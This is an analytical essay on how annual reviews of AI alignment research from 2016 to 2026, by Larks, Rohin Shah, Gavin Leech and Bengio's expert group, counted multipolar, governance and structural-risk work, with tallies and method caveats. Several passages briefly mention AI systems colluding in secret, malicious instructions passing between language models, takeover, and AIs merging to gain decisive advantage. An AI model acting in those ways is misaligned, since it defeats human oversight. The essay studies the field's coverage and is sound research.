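# What the annual reviews of AI alignment research counted, 2016 to 2026: multipolar, governance and structural work

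## What the annual reviews are and how their categories can serve as evidence

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of reducing risks from AI. Both began in a few small institutes after 2000 and grew quickly in the following decade, until it was hard for any one researcher to follow the others' work. From 2016 onward, several people tried to survey the research at regular intervals. Here, "annual review" means any of these surveys, including one that came out weekly but left a database that readers can sort by year.

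The compiler of such a review decides what to list, which headings to use, and what to leave out. These decisions are public and dated, and they show what people in the field took their subject to be.

### The four series

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, produced the oldest series. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates its start to 2016 and describes it as a literature review combined with a comparison of charities. Larks posted the reviews on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the field publishes, for donors who wanted to know where their money would do the most good. The donor reviews therefore go organisation by organisation, commenting on the papers each one produced that year and comparing them with its budget. The last review covers 2021.

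Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018 by emailing it to himself and one test recipient. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter*, described it as a weekly publication of recent content relevant to alignment. Each issue summarizes papers and posts, and most summaries include an opinion from the person who wrote them. A year after it started, the newsletter had 889 subscribers, which Shah estimated was several times the number of researchers in the field. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Alignment Newsletter* gives more than 2,600 for May 2022. The latest episode of the audio edition, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, covers issue 173 and is dated 21 July 2022. The newsletter is useful as a record because its by-product is a database of papers. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah asked readers to think of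 him as the keeper of "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers", with the weekly email as its change log.

Gavin Leech, who posts on LessWrong as technicalities, began the shallow reviews in November 2023 with a co-author who goes by Stag. A larger team published the second in December 2024, and the third covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. The authors chose the word "shallow" because they are not specialists in most of what they list and spend an hour or two on each entry. A typical entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gives a one-sentence summary, a theory of how the work would help, some names, an estimate of how many people work on it in full-time equivalents (FTEs), recent outputs, critics and funders.

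The International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence for one kind of harm at a time, and it cites research papers as references rather than listing them. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An international group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes it for governments. It first appeared in an interim version in 2024.

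| Series | Makers | Years | Main readers | What one issue looks like | Unit of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor reviews | Larks | 2016–2021, yearly | Donors | A chapter on each organisation, its papers and its budget | Organisations |
| Alignment Newsletter | Rohin Shah and other writers | 2018–2022, weekly in principle | Technical safety researchers | Summaries of new papers and posts, with opinions | Papers and posts |
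| Shallow reviews | Gavin Leech and co-authors | 2023–2025, yearly | Researchers, funders, policy staff | An index of short entries, each with links | Research agendas |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert group under Yoshua Bengio | 2024–2026 | Governments | A long assessment of evidence, arranged by type of harm | Risks |

The unit in the shallow reviews is the research agenda, a line of work with shared methods, aims or people. An agenda may span many papers and organisations, and agendas vary enormously in size. The 2024 index gives one entry each to the routine tuning of models by human feedback and similar methods, at more than 1,000 FTEs, and to a project on formalising the boundaries between agents, at half an FTE.

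### Alignment, and three kinds of work at its edge

People in the field disagree about how much "alignment" covers. The 2024 shallow review, by Leech and co-authors, reproduces a list by Peli Grietzer and Tushant Jha of six different problems called "alignment". One is preventing AI agents from taking over. Another is getting advanced agents to learn what humans value. The last is ensuring that AI systems lead to desirable "systemic and long term outcomes", which would bring in a good part of economics and political science. Grietzer and Jha would rather drop the word. The disagreement affects any count of alignment research, because a paper on how AI systems bargain with each other is close to the centre of the field if alignment means good systemic outcomes, but marginal if it means preventing takeover.

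Multipolar work is research on outcomes that several AI systems or developers shape together, with none of them in control. A researcher might put the pricing programs of rival shops into one simulated market to see whether the programs learn to keep prices high. Multipolar work overlaps heavily with cooperative AI, which is research on making AI systems and their users better at reaching outcomes that benefit everyone involved.

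Governance work is research on the laws, institutions, norms and company practices that direct AI development. Examples include working out how an inspector could verify the amount of computing power used to build a new model, and studying which legal liabilities make a company test its products properly.

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI sorted its dangers into accidents and misuse. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. In misuse, a person uses the system unethically, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person's action or a machine's failure. They proposed adding structural risk, which comes from the environment and incentives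 in which people build and use the technology.

Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. On one account, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway schedules meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to turn a crisis into a war. AI could create a similar risk by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles, a state with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Research on how likely this is counts as work on structural risk.

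Accident or misuse is a fair description when a more careful engineer, or one fewer criminal, would have removed much of the danger. When the danger would have stayed about the same whichever individual had behaved differently, it calls for a structural explanation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply the idea in the other direction, to how social structure affects the behaviour of AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

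That case shows why structural risk is hard to count. The crash was an accident by any ordinary standard, but a compiler could correctly file research on it under robust machine vision, company practice or competition between firms. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, acknowledges that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Structural risk also overlaps with governance, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to collective norms and institutions for the remedy. But some governance work, such as a law against deepfakes, is aimed at misuse, and some structural research, such as a simulation of an arms race, involves no law. "Systemic risk", the International AI Safety Report's term for its own class of society-wide harms, doesn't match structural risk exactly either.

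### The charge against the field

Critics of AI safety research, including the researcher Andrew Critch, have argued that it grew up around a single-agent picture, in which the danger is one very capable AI system pursuing the wrong goal, and that this picture led researchers to neglect interacting systems and the social structure around them. This criticism is partly about how much multipolar, governance and structural work there was, and partly about what caused the neglect. The reviews contain only hints about the cause, such as the singular "thing" in "Control the thing", a main heading of the 2024 index. "Neglect" also implies that there should have been more of this work. A tally can't establish how much would have been enough, but a share close to zero year after year would make the criticism hard to dismiss.

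### Reading a review for its categories

The same four questions apply to every review:

1. What does it list one by one?
2. What do its makers say they leave out?
3. Do multipolar work, governance work and structural risk each have a top-level heading, a subheading, or none?
4. What share of the entries falls under each?

The rank of a heading is informative because compilers tend to make headings for topics they expect to find a lot of work on, or want readers to notice. It is weak evidence on its own, because a compiler can promote a topic from subheading to heading without anyone having done new research on it.

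Shares look like more solid evidence than headings, but they have problems too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the number of links as 800 in its introduction, but its methods section says about 700 were included. Seventy papers on a topic would be just under 9% of 800 but 10% of 700. The review also lets a paper appear under several headings, so a reader who adds up the headings may count it twice. By its own account, the review mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. That probably lowers the figures for young lines of research, which multipolar and structural work both were in some years.

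The main difficulty is that the reviews count different units. An invented example is "Bargaining Without Threats", a paper in which two researchers at a small London charity show how AI systems acting for rival companies could divide a contract without sabotage. Larks would have discussed it in the chapter on the charity, so someone who read only the headings of the donor review would not learn that it was about bargaining. Shah would have entered it in the spreadsheet as one paper, under a topic such as "Handling groups of agents". Leech and his co-authors would have listed it as one output of an agenda, under "Understand cooperation" in 2024 and "Multi-agent first" in 2025. In the International AI Safety Report, it might be one of hundreds of references, supporting a sentence about some risk from interacting systems, or it might not appear.

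If the same two people publish three more such papers within the year, the newsletter's count for the topic rises from one to four, while the donor review still counts one organisation, the shallow review one agenda (now with four outputs) and the report for governments one risk. A line drawn through the donor review's figure for 2017, the newsletter's for 2020 and the shallow review's for 2024 would make multipolar research seem to quadruple and then collapse, even if these two people had worked at the same pace throughout. Raw counts from different series therefore cannot go on one curve. Comparing counts within a series is safer, but compilers change their headings and scope often enough that both need checking each time.

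### Three reasons for a low count

A review may contain very little under a given heading for any of three reasons: researchers did little work of that kind, the compiler ruled the work out of scope, or the compiler filed it under another heading. Only the first directly supports a charge of neglect. It is also the hardest to establish from a single review, because that requires ruling out the other two and, ideally, finding a similar result in a count that somebody else made by different rules.

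Scope is easier to check because compilers usually state it. The 2025 shallow review excludes misuse, policy, strategy, "resilience and indirect risk" and several other subjects, so its lack of a governance section is not evidence that governance research was scarce. An organisation can also drop out of the index by changing its subject, even if its staff remain busy. The 2024 shallow review treats one organisation as out of scope because it is "Now a governance org".

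Some limits of scope have more to do with the compiler than with any policy. Shah admitted in 2019 that he often passed over good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should reason, because he found it hard to understand. A thin record of agent foundations in his spreadsheet therefore partly reflects his training. If compilers who set out to map all of AI safety regularly left out all social research, that would be evidence of how they saw the field, though not of how much social research existed. The shallow reviews have "technical" in their title from 2024 on, so their exclusion of policy looks more like a division of labour.

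Work listed under another name is the easiest of the three to miss. In the 2024 shallow review, the obvious place to look for multipolar research is "Understand cooperation", but three papers about several systems at once are listed among the outputs of an agenda for attacking current models to see what goes wrong. They cover secret collusion between AI systems, malicious instructions that pass from one language model to the next, and the harm people can do by combining models that are each safe alone. A count that relied on headings would miss all three. The review itself remarks that much of the best material ended up under "miscellaneous", and raises the question of whether the fault lies in its taxonomy or in using a tree at all.

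## The first donor reviews, 2016 and 2017

Larks published the first donor review in December 2016 and knew of no earlier attempt to compare the organisations working on AI risk. The review's title includes "2017", so sorting the series by title places it a year too late. The second review followed in December 2017.

### How Larks decided where to give

Larks began by collecting the year's papers on existential risk, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Each review came out before December's papers did, so its year ran from December to November.

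Larks then assigned each paper to an organisation. Most papers had several authors from different places, and Larks assumed that the first author had usually done most of the work. When an author belonged to both a university and a safety group, Larks credited the safety group.

Larks then judged how much each paper added on problems such as how an AI should act under moral uncertainty, and favoured papers that researchers with no interest in safety would not have written anyway. These judgements had no common measure like the years of life saved by a donation, which an evaluator of health charities can estimate, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe. Larks also admitted to not following the mathematics in some of the papers.

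Finally, Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget, considered whether more money would buy more research, and chose where to donate. In both reviews, Larks wrote the decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

The 2016 review sorted organisations into two groups. The technical safety group included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research in Berkeley; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; OpenAI; and Stuart Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI. The strategy and outreach group included the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the Global Priorities Project, AI Impacts and a few smaller groups. Strategy therefore had a main heading in 2016, but the headings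 grouped organisations rather than papers. Larks dropped the division in 2017 and gave a chapter each to MIRI, FHI, GCRI, CSER, AI Impacts and Russell's centre, then covered everyone else in two sections at the end.

The budgets were small by later standards and very unequal. MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and $1.9 million in 2017. GCRI's budget fell from about $170,000 to $117,000 when its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended, and AI Impacts ran on about $60,000. CSER's budget was around £750,000, and Larks guessed that a bit less than half of it went to AI. GCRI also studied other disasters, so dividing its AI papers by its whole budget would understate its productivity. Even without adjusting for this, Larks called GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

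### What earned no credit

Larks favored finished papers and left out most blog posts, outreach and conferences. This was partly because papers are easier to assess, and partly because Larks believed progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. CSER had held workshops on AI and decision theory, for instance, but Larks was wary of crediting events that outsiders couldn't judge, and thought a good workshop should lead to papers that could be assessed.

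An organisation could also ask to be left out, as FHI did in 2017. Larks was disappointed, because FHI had an impressive list of publications that year and would have been a strong candidate for a donation. Larks cut the chapter on FHI to a few remarks. The second review probably covered less strategy research as a result, since Larks had described FHI's work the year before as more varied than MIRI's and as including strategy.

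Some groups never appeared in the reviews. A commenter on the first review suggested adding the Foundational Research Institute, which had published several papers related to AI safety and was drafting a strategy paper on the forms AI risk might take. Another reader said the commenter should have disclosed working there. In 2017 a researcher at the institute again asked Larks to include it in the next comparison.

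### The case against campaigning for regulation

By the 2016 review, Larks had come to think that regulation was a mistake, although it looked like a natural answer to AI risk. Economists call this kind of risk a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, and the usual remedies are taxes and legal liability. The case for outright regulation was that a catastrophe could be irreversible. Larks repeated the reasons against regulation almost word for word in 2017.

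Larks argued that governments consult experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so no useful law would come before leading machine-learning researchers agreed that there was a problem. Pressing for law too early would make that agreement harder to reach, because researchers would see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of technology, like those who fought genetically modified food. Researchers who resented a rule would also be harder to persuade to be more careful than it required, and the rules might not work anyway. Larks could think of only nuclear power as a case where scientists had accepted strict safety regulation fairly happily, and there many of the people who first raised the alarm were scientists themselves. Larks concluded that "policy outreach to the general population is probably negative in expectation".

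The last step is the weakest because the premises are about lobbying governments, but the conclusion is about talking to the public. It follows only if researchers would find public campaigns as hostile as lobbying. One commenter disagreed for other reasons, thinking that the field was probably losing and so should accept bigger risks, and that most routes to success required a good part of the population to understand the danger.

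This view of policy only partly shaped what Larks credited. Larks didn't examine one small group in detail because it mainly wrote magazine articles. Larks also said that joint work by FHI and the Global Priorities Project on regulating unlikely disasters was solid economics but would probably make little difference to AI. Larks was more favorable to research on strategy, and praised a paper by Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, on whether AI developers should publish their work openly. In 2016 Larks also praised a paper by GCRI's Seth Baum, saying that it had significantly informed Larks's thinking.

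*On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2017) is about how to get AI developers to want safe designs. Baum proposed cultivating social norms among them, choosing messengers they respect and framing the message to appeal to them. He also warned against talk of an "AI arms race", which by Larks's account he considered harmful to a culture of safety. This kind of governance research suits Larks's position because it relies on influencing researchers' opinions rather than on law.

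Larks's argument for discounting advocacy is about how laws get made, and it would apply just as well if the danger came from a hundred competing AI systems. So it also doesn't fit critics' later explanation that the field neglected social questions because it pictured a single AI agent.

### Research on several agents, without a heading

Neither review has a heading for multipolar work. It appears in the chapters on organisations, or among papers by outsiders.

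The 2016 review discusses two such papers, both in the chapter on MIRI. The first concerns programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The theorem ignores the limits on time and memory that real programs have. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that accounts for them. Earlier schemes relied on a program checking that the other was identical to itself, a test that fails if the two differ in some trivial way. Larks also saw a danger that separate unfriendly AIs might use the same reasoning to cooperate with each other.

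*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, addresses a different problem. A Bayesian agent learns by shifting its confidence among the possibilities it allowed for at the start, so it must have given the truth a nonzero probability. This is hard to arrange when the world contains other equally capable agents that are also trying to model the first one. The paper constructs a class of possible worlds that includes worlds with such agents, and shows that an agent reasoning over this class does give the truth a nonzero probability.

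Larks named both among the five or so most valuable papers of 2016. Both are mathematical work on interacting agents, but they study how an ideal agent should reason and don't deal with what happens to a society in which many AI systems compete.

Larks's 2016 review ends with a list of questions that research had hardly addressed that year, including how to combine the values of several people and how to prevent a small group from gaining undue influence by reaching advanced AI first. The list contains nothing about AI systems interacting with each other.

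A paper on the first of those questions appeared the next month. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagined two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI together. If they can't agree on how it should treat their competing wishes, they may build rival systems in an arms race, with less time to make either one safe. The obvious compromise is to give each nation's utility function $U$ (a numerical measure of how good it considers an outcome) a fixed weight $w$, and have the machine maximise the sum $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$. Critch showed that when the two have different beliefs about the world, this generally isn't Pareto optimal, which means that some other arrangement would look better to both. An optimal machine must instead maximise

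$$w^1\,\mathbb{E}^1[U^1] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}^2[U^2],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^1$ is the expectation according to the first nation's beliefs and $\mathbb{E}^2$ the expectation according to the second's.

As the machine observes the world, each side's weight changes in proportion to how well its beliefs predicted the observations. If two nations start with equal weights, and the machine observes something that one had given a probability of 80% and the other 20%, the first nation's interests then count four times as much as the second's.

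Larks liked the paper but took this result as a reason to doubt its assumptions. Larks argued that someone negotiating over an AI would surely want it to use what it learned to serve them better, not to decide that they were a fool and ignore them. A commenter answered that the arrangement amounts to a bet. If Alice is sure that a nearby star has more than ten planets and Bob is sure that it has fewer, both will think an AI that favours whoever turns out to be right is an excellent deal. Larks conceded that well-informed states might join such an agreement because they expected to outsmart a rival, and that this might help to avoid an arms race.

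Critch also wrote a version with Stuart Russell, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Larks treats the two as one paper in the text but lists them separately in the bibliography.

MIRI's other multipolar work of 2017 is missing from the bibliography. When Larks asked for the institute's main achievements of the year, MIRI pointed to posts on its research forum, especially a series on finding game-theoretic agents that can stably model each other. Larks considered the posts work in progress and held off reviewing them until somebody wrote them up as papers. Larks conceded that MIRI seemed to be speeding up if the posts were counted, but that without them 2017 looked like "something of a 'down year'". A count based on the bibliography therefore misses research on interacting agents that MIRI put forward as some of its best.

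The section on work by other parties includes two more papers. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Joshua Gans, an economist at Toronto, considered a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to do it. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip AI would need to switch on an AI that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would keep everything it took, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem as the humans who built it, and if it is clever enough to see this, it never switches the specialist on. Larks doubted the assumption, since an AI could presumably give its helpers special abilities and the same goal as its own, and thought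 nobody should rely on the result in any case.

The other paper, *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The researchers trained pairs of agents that share a single reward. In such teams, one agent may learn to do the job while the other learns to stay out of the way because its attempts lower the team's reward. The researchers trained the agents using a learned split of the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, which worked better than training them as one unit or separately. Larks mentioned the paper as impressive research that seemed relevant to safety. The method is meant to make teams of agents perform better, with uses such as coordinating vehicles and traffic signals.

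### Counting the entries

Cases like the DeepMind paper are why the count needs a rule. Under the rule used here, multipolar work counts only if it bears on risk, and it includes work on parties with different aims who build or own one AI together. Governance work shares a column with research on strategy, such as how competition shapes AI development. Forecasts, general ethics and work on other disasters don't count. Each entry is classified by its main subject, or by its title if Larks doesn't discuss it.

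| Review | Entries in bibliography | Multipolar | Governance and strategy | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67 | 2 (3%) | 6 (9%) | 8 (12%) |
| 2017 | 65 | 3 (5%) | 4 (6%) | 7 (11%) |

The multipolar entries are the two MIRI papers in 2016 and, in 2017, Gans's paper and the two versions of Critch's. The 2016 governance and strategy entries are Bostrom on openness, Baum on promoting safe designs, Baum and his GCRI colleague Tony Barrett on managing the risks of superintelligence research, a paper on legal liability for autonomous systems, a White House report on AI, and MIRI's submission to the White House. The 2017 entries are a policy white paper from the Foresight Institute and three papers by Baum, one of which was also on the 2016 list. Without GCRI, whose budget was one-sixteenth of MIRI's, the 2017 review would have had almost no governance research to list.

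A more generous coder might add four borderline entries to each year. For 2016, these would be a survey of expert forecasts, a model of the paths to an AI catastrophe, a paper on getting reliable work from a crowd that includes cheats, and a paper on ethics in collective decisions. For 2017, they would be the DeepMind paper, another survey of experts, Baum's paper on whose values an AI should learn, and a paper on connected vehicles. The totals would rise to 18% and 17%. Counting Critch's two versions as one would bring the multipolar share for 2017 back to 3%.

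There are so few papers that a single one changes a year's share by about one and a half percentage points, so the difference between 2016 and 2017 means nothing. The bibliographies are also mixed, and the second includes a paper on segmenting cells in microscope images and a comic blog post in the voice of G. K. Chesterton. Still, multipolar work is scarce under either reading, and it would be common only if the bibliographies had left out many forum posts on it.

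Larks's own donations were not what one might expect from the policy argument. In 2016 Larks gave to MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more going to MIRI, and made a smaller donation to GCRI. In 2017 Larks made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. GCRI faced less competition that year because FHI had withdrawn from consideration and Russell's centre wasn't seeking money. But Larks also praised GCRI for producing so much on a small budget, and most of the AI research it had produced was on strategy and policy.

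## The Alignment Newsletter and its categories, 2018 to 2022

Larks grouped each year's papers by the organisation that produced them, while Shah's Alignment Newsletter grouped papers by topic. Research on several agents was never a separate subject in the first donor reviews, but the newsletter gave it a heading, "Handling groups of agents", under the main heading "Technical AI alignment".

### From the spreadsheet to the email

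The newsletter began at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Someone at a seminar there suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it alone. He sent the newsletter to colleagues for nearly two months before making it public.

The spreadsheet was the source of the emails from the start. HumanCompatibleAI's *recon-email* (2018) is a small program that Shah set up ten days before the first public issue. It turns a downloaded copy of the spreadsheet into two drafts, a private one for a few reviewers and a public one for subscribers. An item therefore had to be in the spreadsheet before it could be emailed to subscribers, but it could also be there without ever being emailed. Readers could search the spreadsheet for a title or browse it by category, and read the summary and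 opinion if Shah or a contributor had written them.

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah listed the places where he found material: other newsletters, blogs, Twitter, and Arxiv Sanity, a site for finding new preprints. By April 2019, Twitter kept showing him attention-grabbing posts with little academic content, and Arxiv Sanity, which had been his main source of academic papers, was "basically not working any more". He had found no replacement, and thought he might start summarising older papers that interested him. Sorting the summaries by issue date would then put some papers in the wrong year.

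These channels probably favoured some subjects over others. A preprint on reinforcement learning could reach Shah by several routes, but an article on legal liability in a law journal would have reached him only if someone in his circle mentioned it.

Richard Ngo joined Shah in September 2018 and wrote on a variety of topics. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and focused on robustness and uncertainty. Each issue still took about 15 hours of Shah's time. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that the team had grown to eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Most of the new writers produced a fair number of summaries and then gradually stopped contributing. By 2021 Shah was again writing most of the content.

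The spreadsheet's contents depended partly on who volunteered to write summaries. If a specialist had been summarising robustness papers, that category would have grown faster than one without a specialist, even if researchers had published equally on both subjects.

The newsletter's pace also varied. Shah had reached issue 145 by the third anniversary in April 2021, compared with 157 on a strictly weekly schedule, partly because the newsletter came out every two weeks in the summer of 2019. He and his contributors published 28 more issues in the next 67 weeks or so, ending in July 2022. The raw count for any category would almost certainly drop in the final year, so readers could learn much about the subject only from each category's share of the total.

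### What the headings imply about alignment

One issue carried Shah's summary of a post by Jesse Clifton on multi-agent research at the Center on Long-Term Risk under "Handling groups of agents", a subheading of "Technical AI alignment". Under another of its subheadings, "Learning human intent", issue 123 (*Inferring what is valuable in order to align recommender systems*) covered a method for teaching a machine a task from people's unintended reactions to what it does.

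Shah treated the behaviour of several agents as a technical alignment problem, at the same level as working out what one person wants. This idea of alignment is broader than preventing a takeover by a single system, and it counts against the strongest version of the critics' charge, that the field had no place for multipolar work. But a category can exist with very little work in it. Shah wrote that he had introduced the categories partly to break up a "wall of text", and that they made intuitive sense to him, though perhaps less to other people.

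Shah treated governance differently, as a field related to but separate from alignment, much like general progress in AI. Commenting on the 2020 donor review, he described his coverage as mostly the technical alignment problem, with some attention to AI governance and AI capabilities. On this division, a method for stopping two companies' AI systems from making threats when they negotiate with each other would count as alignment research, but a study of how a treaty could stop the companies from racing each other would not, even if both would prevent the same disaster.

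Some papers could have been classed as either structural or technical alignment work. The highlight of issue 123 was a paper on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on a website. A political scientist might study these as a structural risk, since they affect what whole societies read and a company's income depends on holding people's attention. Shah was interested in the paper because it seemed to solve, for existing systems, a problem analogous to alignment, namely how to give a system a good objective when nobody can directly observe what users value. He recommended it even to readers who cared only about superintelligent machines.

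Structural risk could also appear as one item in a longer list, as when a late issue of Shah's newsletter summarised a classification of the harms of language models. One class covers automation, access and the environment, and includes the harm from models supporting applications that benefit some groups far more than others. The classification also includes malicious use and leaks of private information. A count would record the summary as one entry on language models, without showing that it covered unequal benefits.

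### How the selection changed

Shah wanted the spreadsheet to become a fairly comprehensive database of AI safety literature, but said in 2019 that it wasn't one. Its coverage of agent foundations was thin, and it had no content from before 2018. He was also falling behind, especially after the Alignment Forum opened and gave him more writing he wanted to cover. He preferred to summarise a smaller fraction of the work while still adding links to papers he hadn't read. From then on, counting links could give a different picture of a year's research than counting summaries.

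Two years later, Shah was leaving articles out for a different reason. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he explained that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and now chose articles partly by how much they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He covered fewer articles per issue than in 2019, although the field was producing more, and expected other researchers would have picked quite a different set. He still thought the newsletter was a good overview of the field, but not as good as it had been.

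This affects any comparison between early and late years, because a subject's share of the summaries can change while its share of the research stays the same. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers in 2018 and 100 in 2021, and ten in each year are about groups of agents. If Shah summarises 60 of the 2018 papers without favouring any subject, about six will be about groups of agents, or 10%. If he is stricter in 2021 and summarises only 30, but still finds six of the multi-agent papers interesting, their share doubles to 20%. If he finds only one interesting, it falls to about 3%.

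Shah also warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He chose papers for ideas that other researchers would gain from hearing about, so steady progress on a known problem could be very important and still not be included. When he was lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it.

Some topics got an entire issue. His examples in 2021 were Cartesian frames (a mathematical way of describing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings), forecasts of advanced AI based on comparisons with biology, arguments that AI will be safe by default, and assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must infer. None of the four is about governance or rival AI systems, but they were only examples. Issue 103 took its title from ARCHES, a research agenda that Critch co-wrote and that strongly emphasizes interacting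 systems.

Shah's own views make it hard to explain gaps in the newsletter by loyalty to the single-agent picture, which is most closely associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In 2019 Shah worried that because nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, they might all come to hold some belief just because it had appeared there. The most likely example he could think of was his own "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety". He wasn't very concerned, because that paradigm still seemed to him quite prevalent among researchers. His impression is useful evidence for the critics because he was reading as much of the literature as anyone, but it is still only an impression. He also didn't say that he objected to the paradigm because of the number of agents.

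### The review of 2018 and 2019

In January 2020 Shah published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long essay on the field. It covers 2019 and some earlier work. He estimated that he had about 500 articles to choose from, and he linked to more than 300, most of which the newsletter had already summarised. He named no authors or organisations, so that readers could judge the ideas without relying on their authors' reputations.

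The essay's short version has fourteen labelled topics, including value learning, robustness, interpretability, oracles, forecasting and field building. None is for governance or groups of agents, although the newsletter had a heading for the latter. The long version has a part called "Strategy and coordination", which Shah introduced as "meta" work that tries to predict the future to decide which research matters most. It covers the speed of AI progress, the importance of computing power, weaknesses in AI research as a science, and methods of forecasting. The short version puts most of this material under "Forecasting". The only coordination discussed in "Strategy and coordination" is between AI systems.

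Shah advised readers of the long version not to pay too much attention to its hierarchy, because he had found AI safety work hard to cluster and had put his effort into making the prose flow. He ordered the topics to bring out connections between them, not to rank them by importance.

The section on Comprehensive AI Services departs most from the single-agent picture. In this model, many specialised, competing AI services do different tasks, much as people have different jobs. Together they can do anything, including developing new services. Some services do AI research, so the technology keeps improving without any single system having to rewrite itself into a superintelligence. Critics replied that one integrated system, trained end to end, would eventually outperform a collection of modules. Defenders answered that services can be integrated through coordination. They also compared the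 criticism to an earlier fear that firms under capitalism would grow too large, which they thought had proved mistaken.

Shah noted that the model doesn't imply safety. It makes the traditional risks less likely than people had thought, but "other emergent risks are perhaps greater". The section doesn't describe those other risks, which would interest readers looking for multipolar work. It treats the model mainly as an objection to the usual argument for AI risk.

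Other passages involve several AI systems but are about other subjects. As a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities, Shah included the idea that AI systems with different goals might merge and pursue a joint one. This would let them avoid the problems human corporations have in getting employees to act in the owners' interests, and they might form monopolies and gain a decisive advantage. A poker program that beat several human opponents, a team of programs that won at the video game Dota, and agents that learned surprising tactics at hide-and-seek appear as examples of progress in AI.

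Shah also wrote at length about methods that use many agents to train one system. In debate, two copies of an AI argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's lies. In iterated amplification, a tree of assistants works on a task, and each assistant answers a small part of it. He reported the worry that a large agent made up of small aligned agents might not itself be aligned. Critics of the field make a similar point about societies of AI systems, but in these methods all the agents share one design and one developer. He also mentioned that social scientists could help train humans to break questions into parts.

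The word "multipolar" appears in a reader's comment on the essay, but not in the essay itself. One way to teach an AI human values is to observe people's behaviour and separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The commenter argued that if several developers were competing, each would be tempted to attribute more of the behaviour to mistakes, because its AI would then act a little more effectively, at the risk of copying human values less faithfully. This is an argument about structural risk, since competition would push every developer towards a worse choice even if they all understood the danger.

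### How the space divides

The essay has 300 links in running prose, and many articles get only part of a sentence, so counting words is more practical than counting entries. The table below gives word counts for the long version, rounded to the nearest 50. Shah put its total length at about 8,300 words. For the three comparison subjects, the counts include everything under his headings for them. "Interacting AI systems" covers the section on services and the paragraph on merging, but not debate and amplification, because one developer controls all the agents in those. "Governance" covers two news items, one on the founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington, and one on OpenAI's change to a limited-profit structure.

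| Subject | Words | Share of the long version |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1,250 | 15% |
| Value learning | 1,100 | 13% |
| Interacting AI systems | 350 | 4% |
| Interpretability | 200 | 2% |
| Governance | under 50 | under 1% |

A broader count of the material on interacting systems would add two short passages, raising the share to about 5%. One is about AIs that might outcompete humans economically. The other describes two ways things could gradually go wrong, including a society that gets better and better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure.

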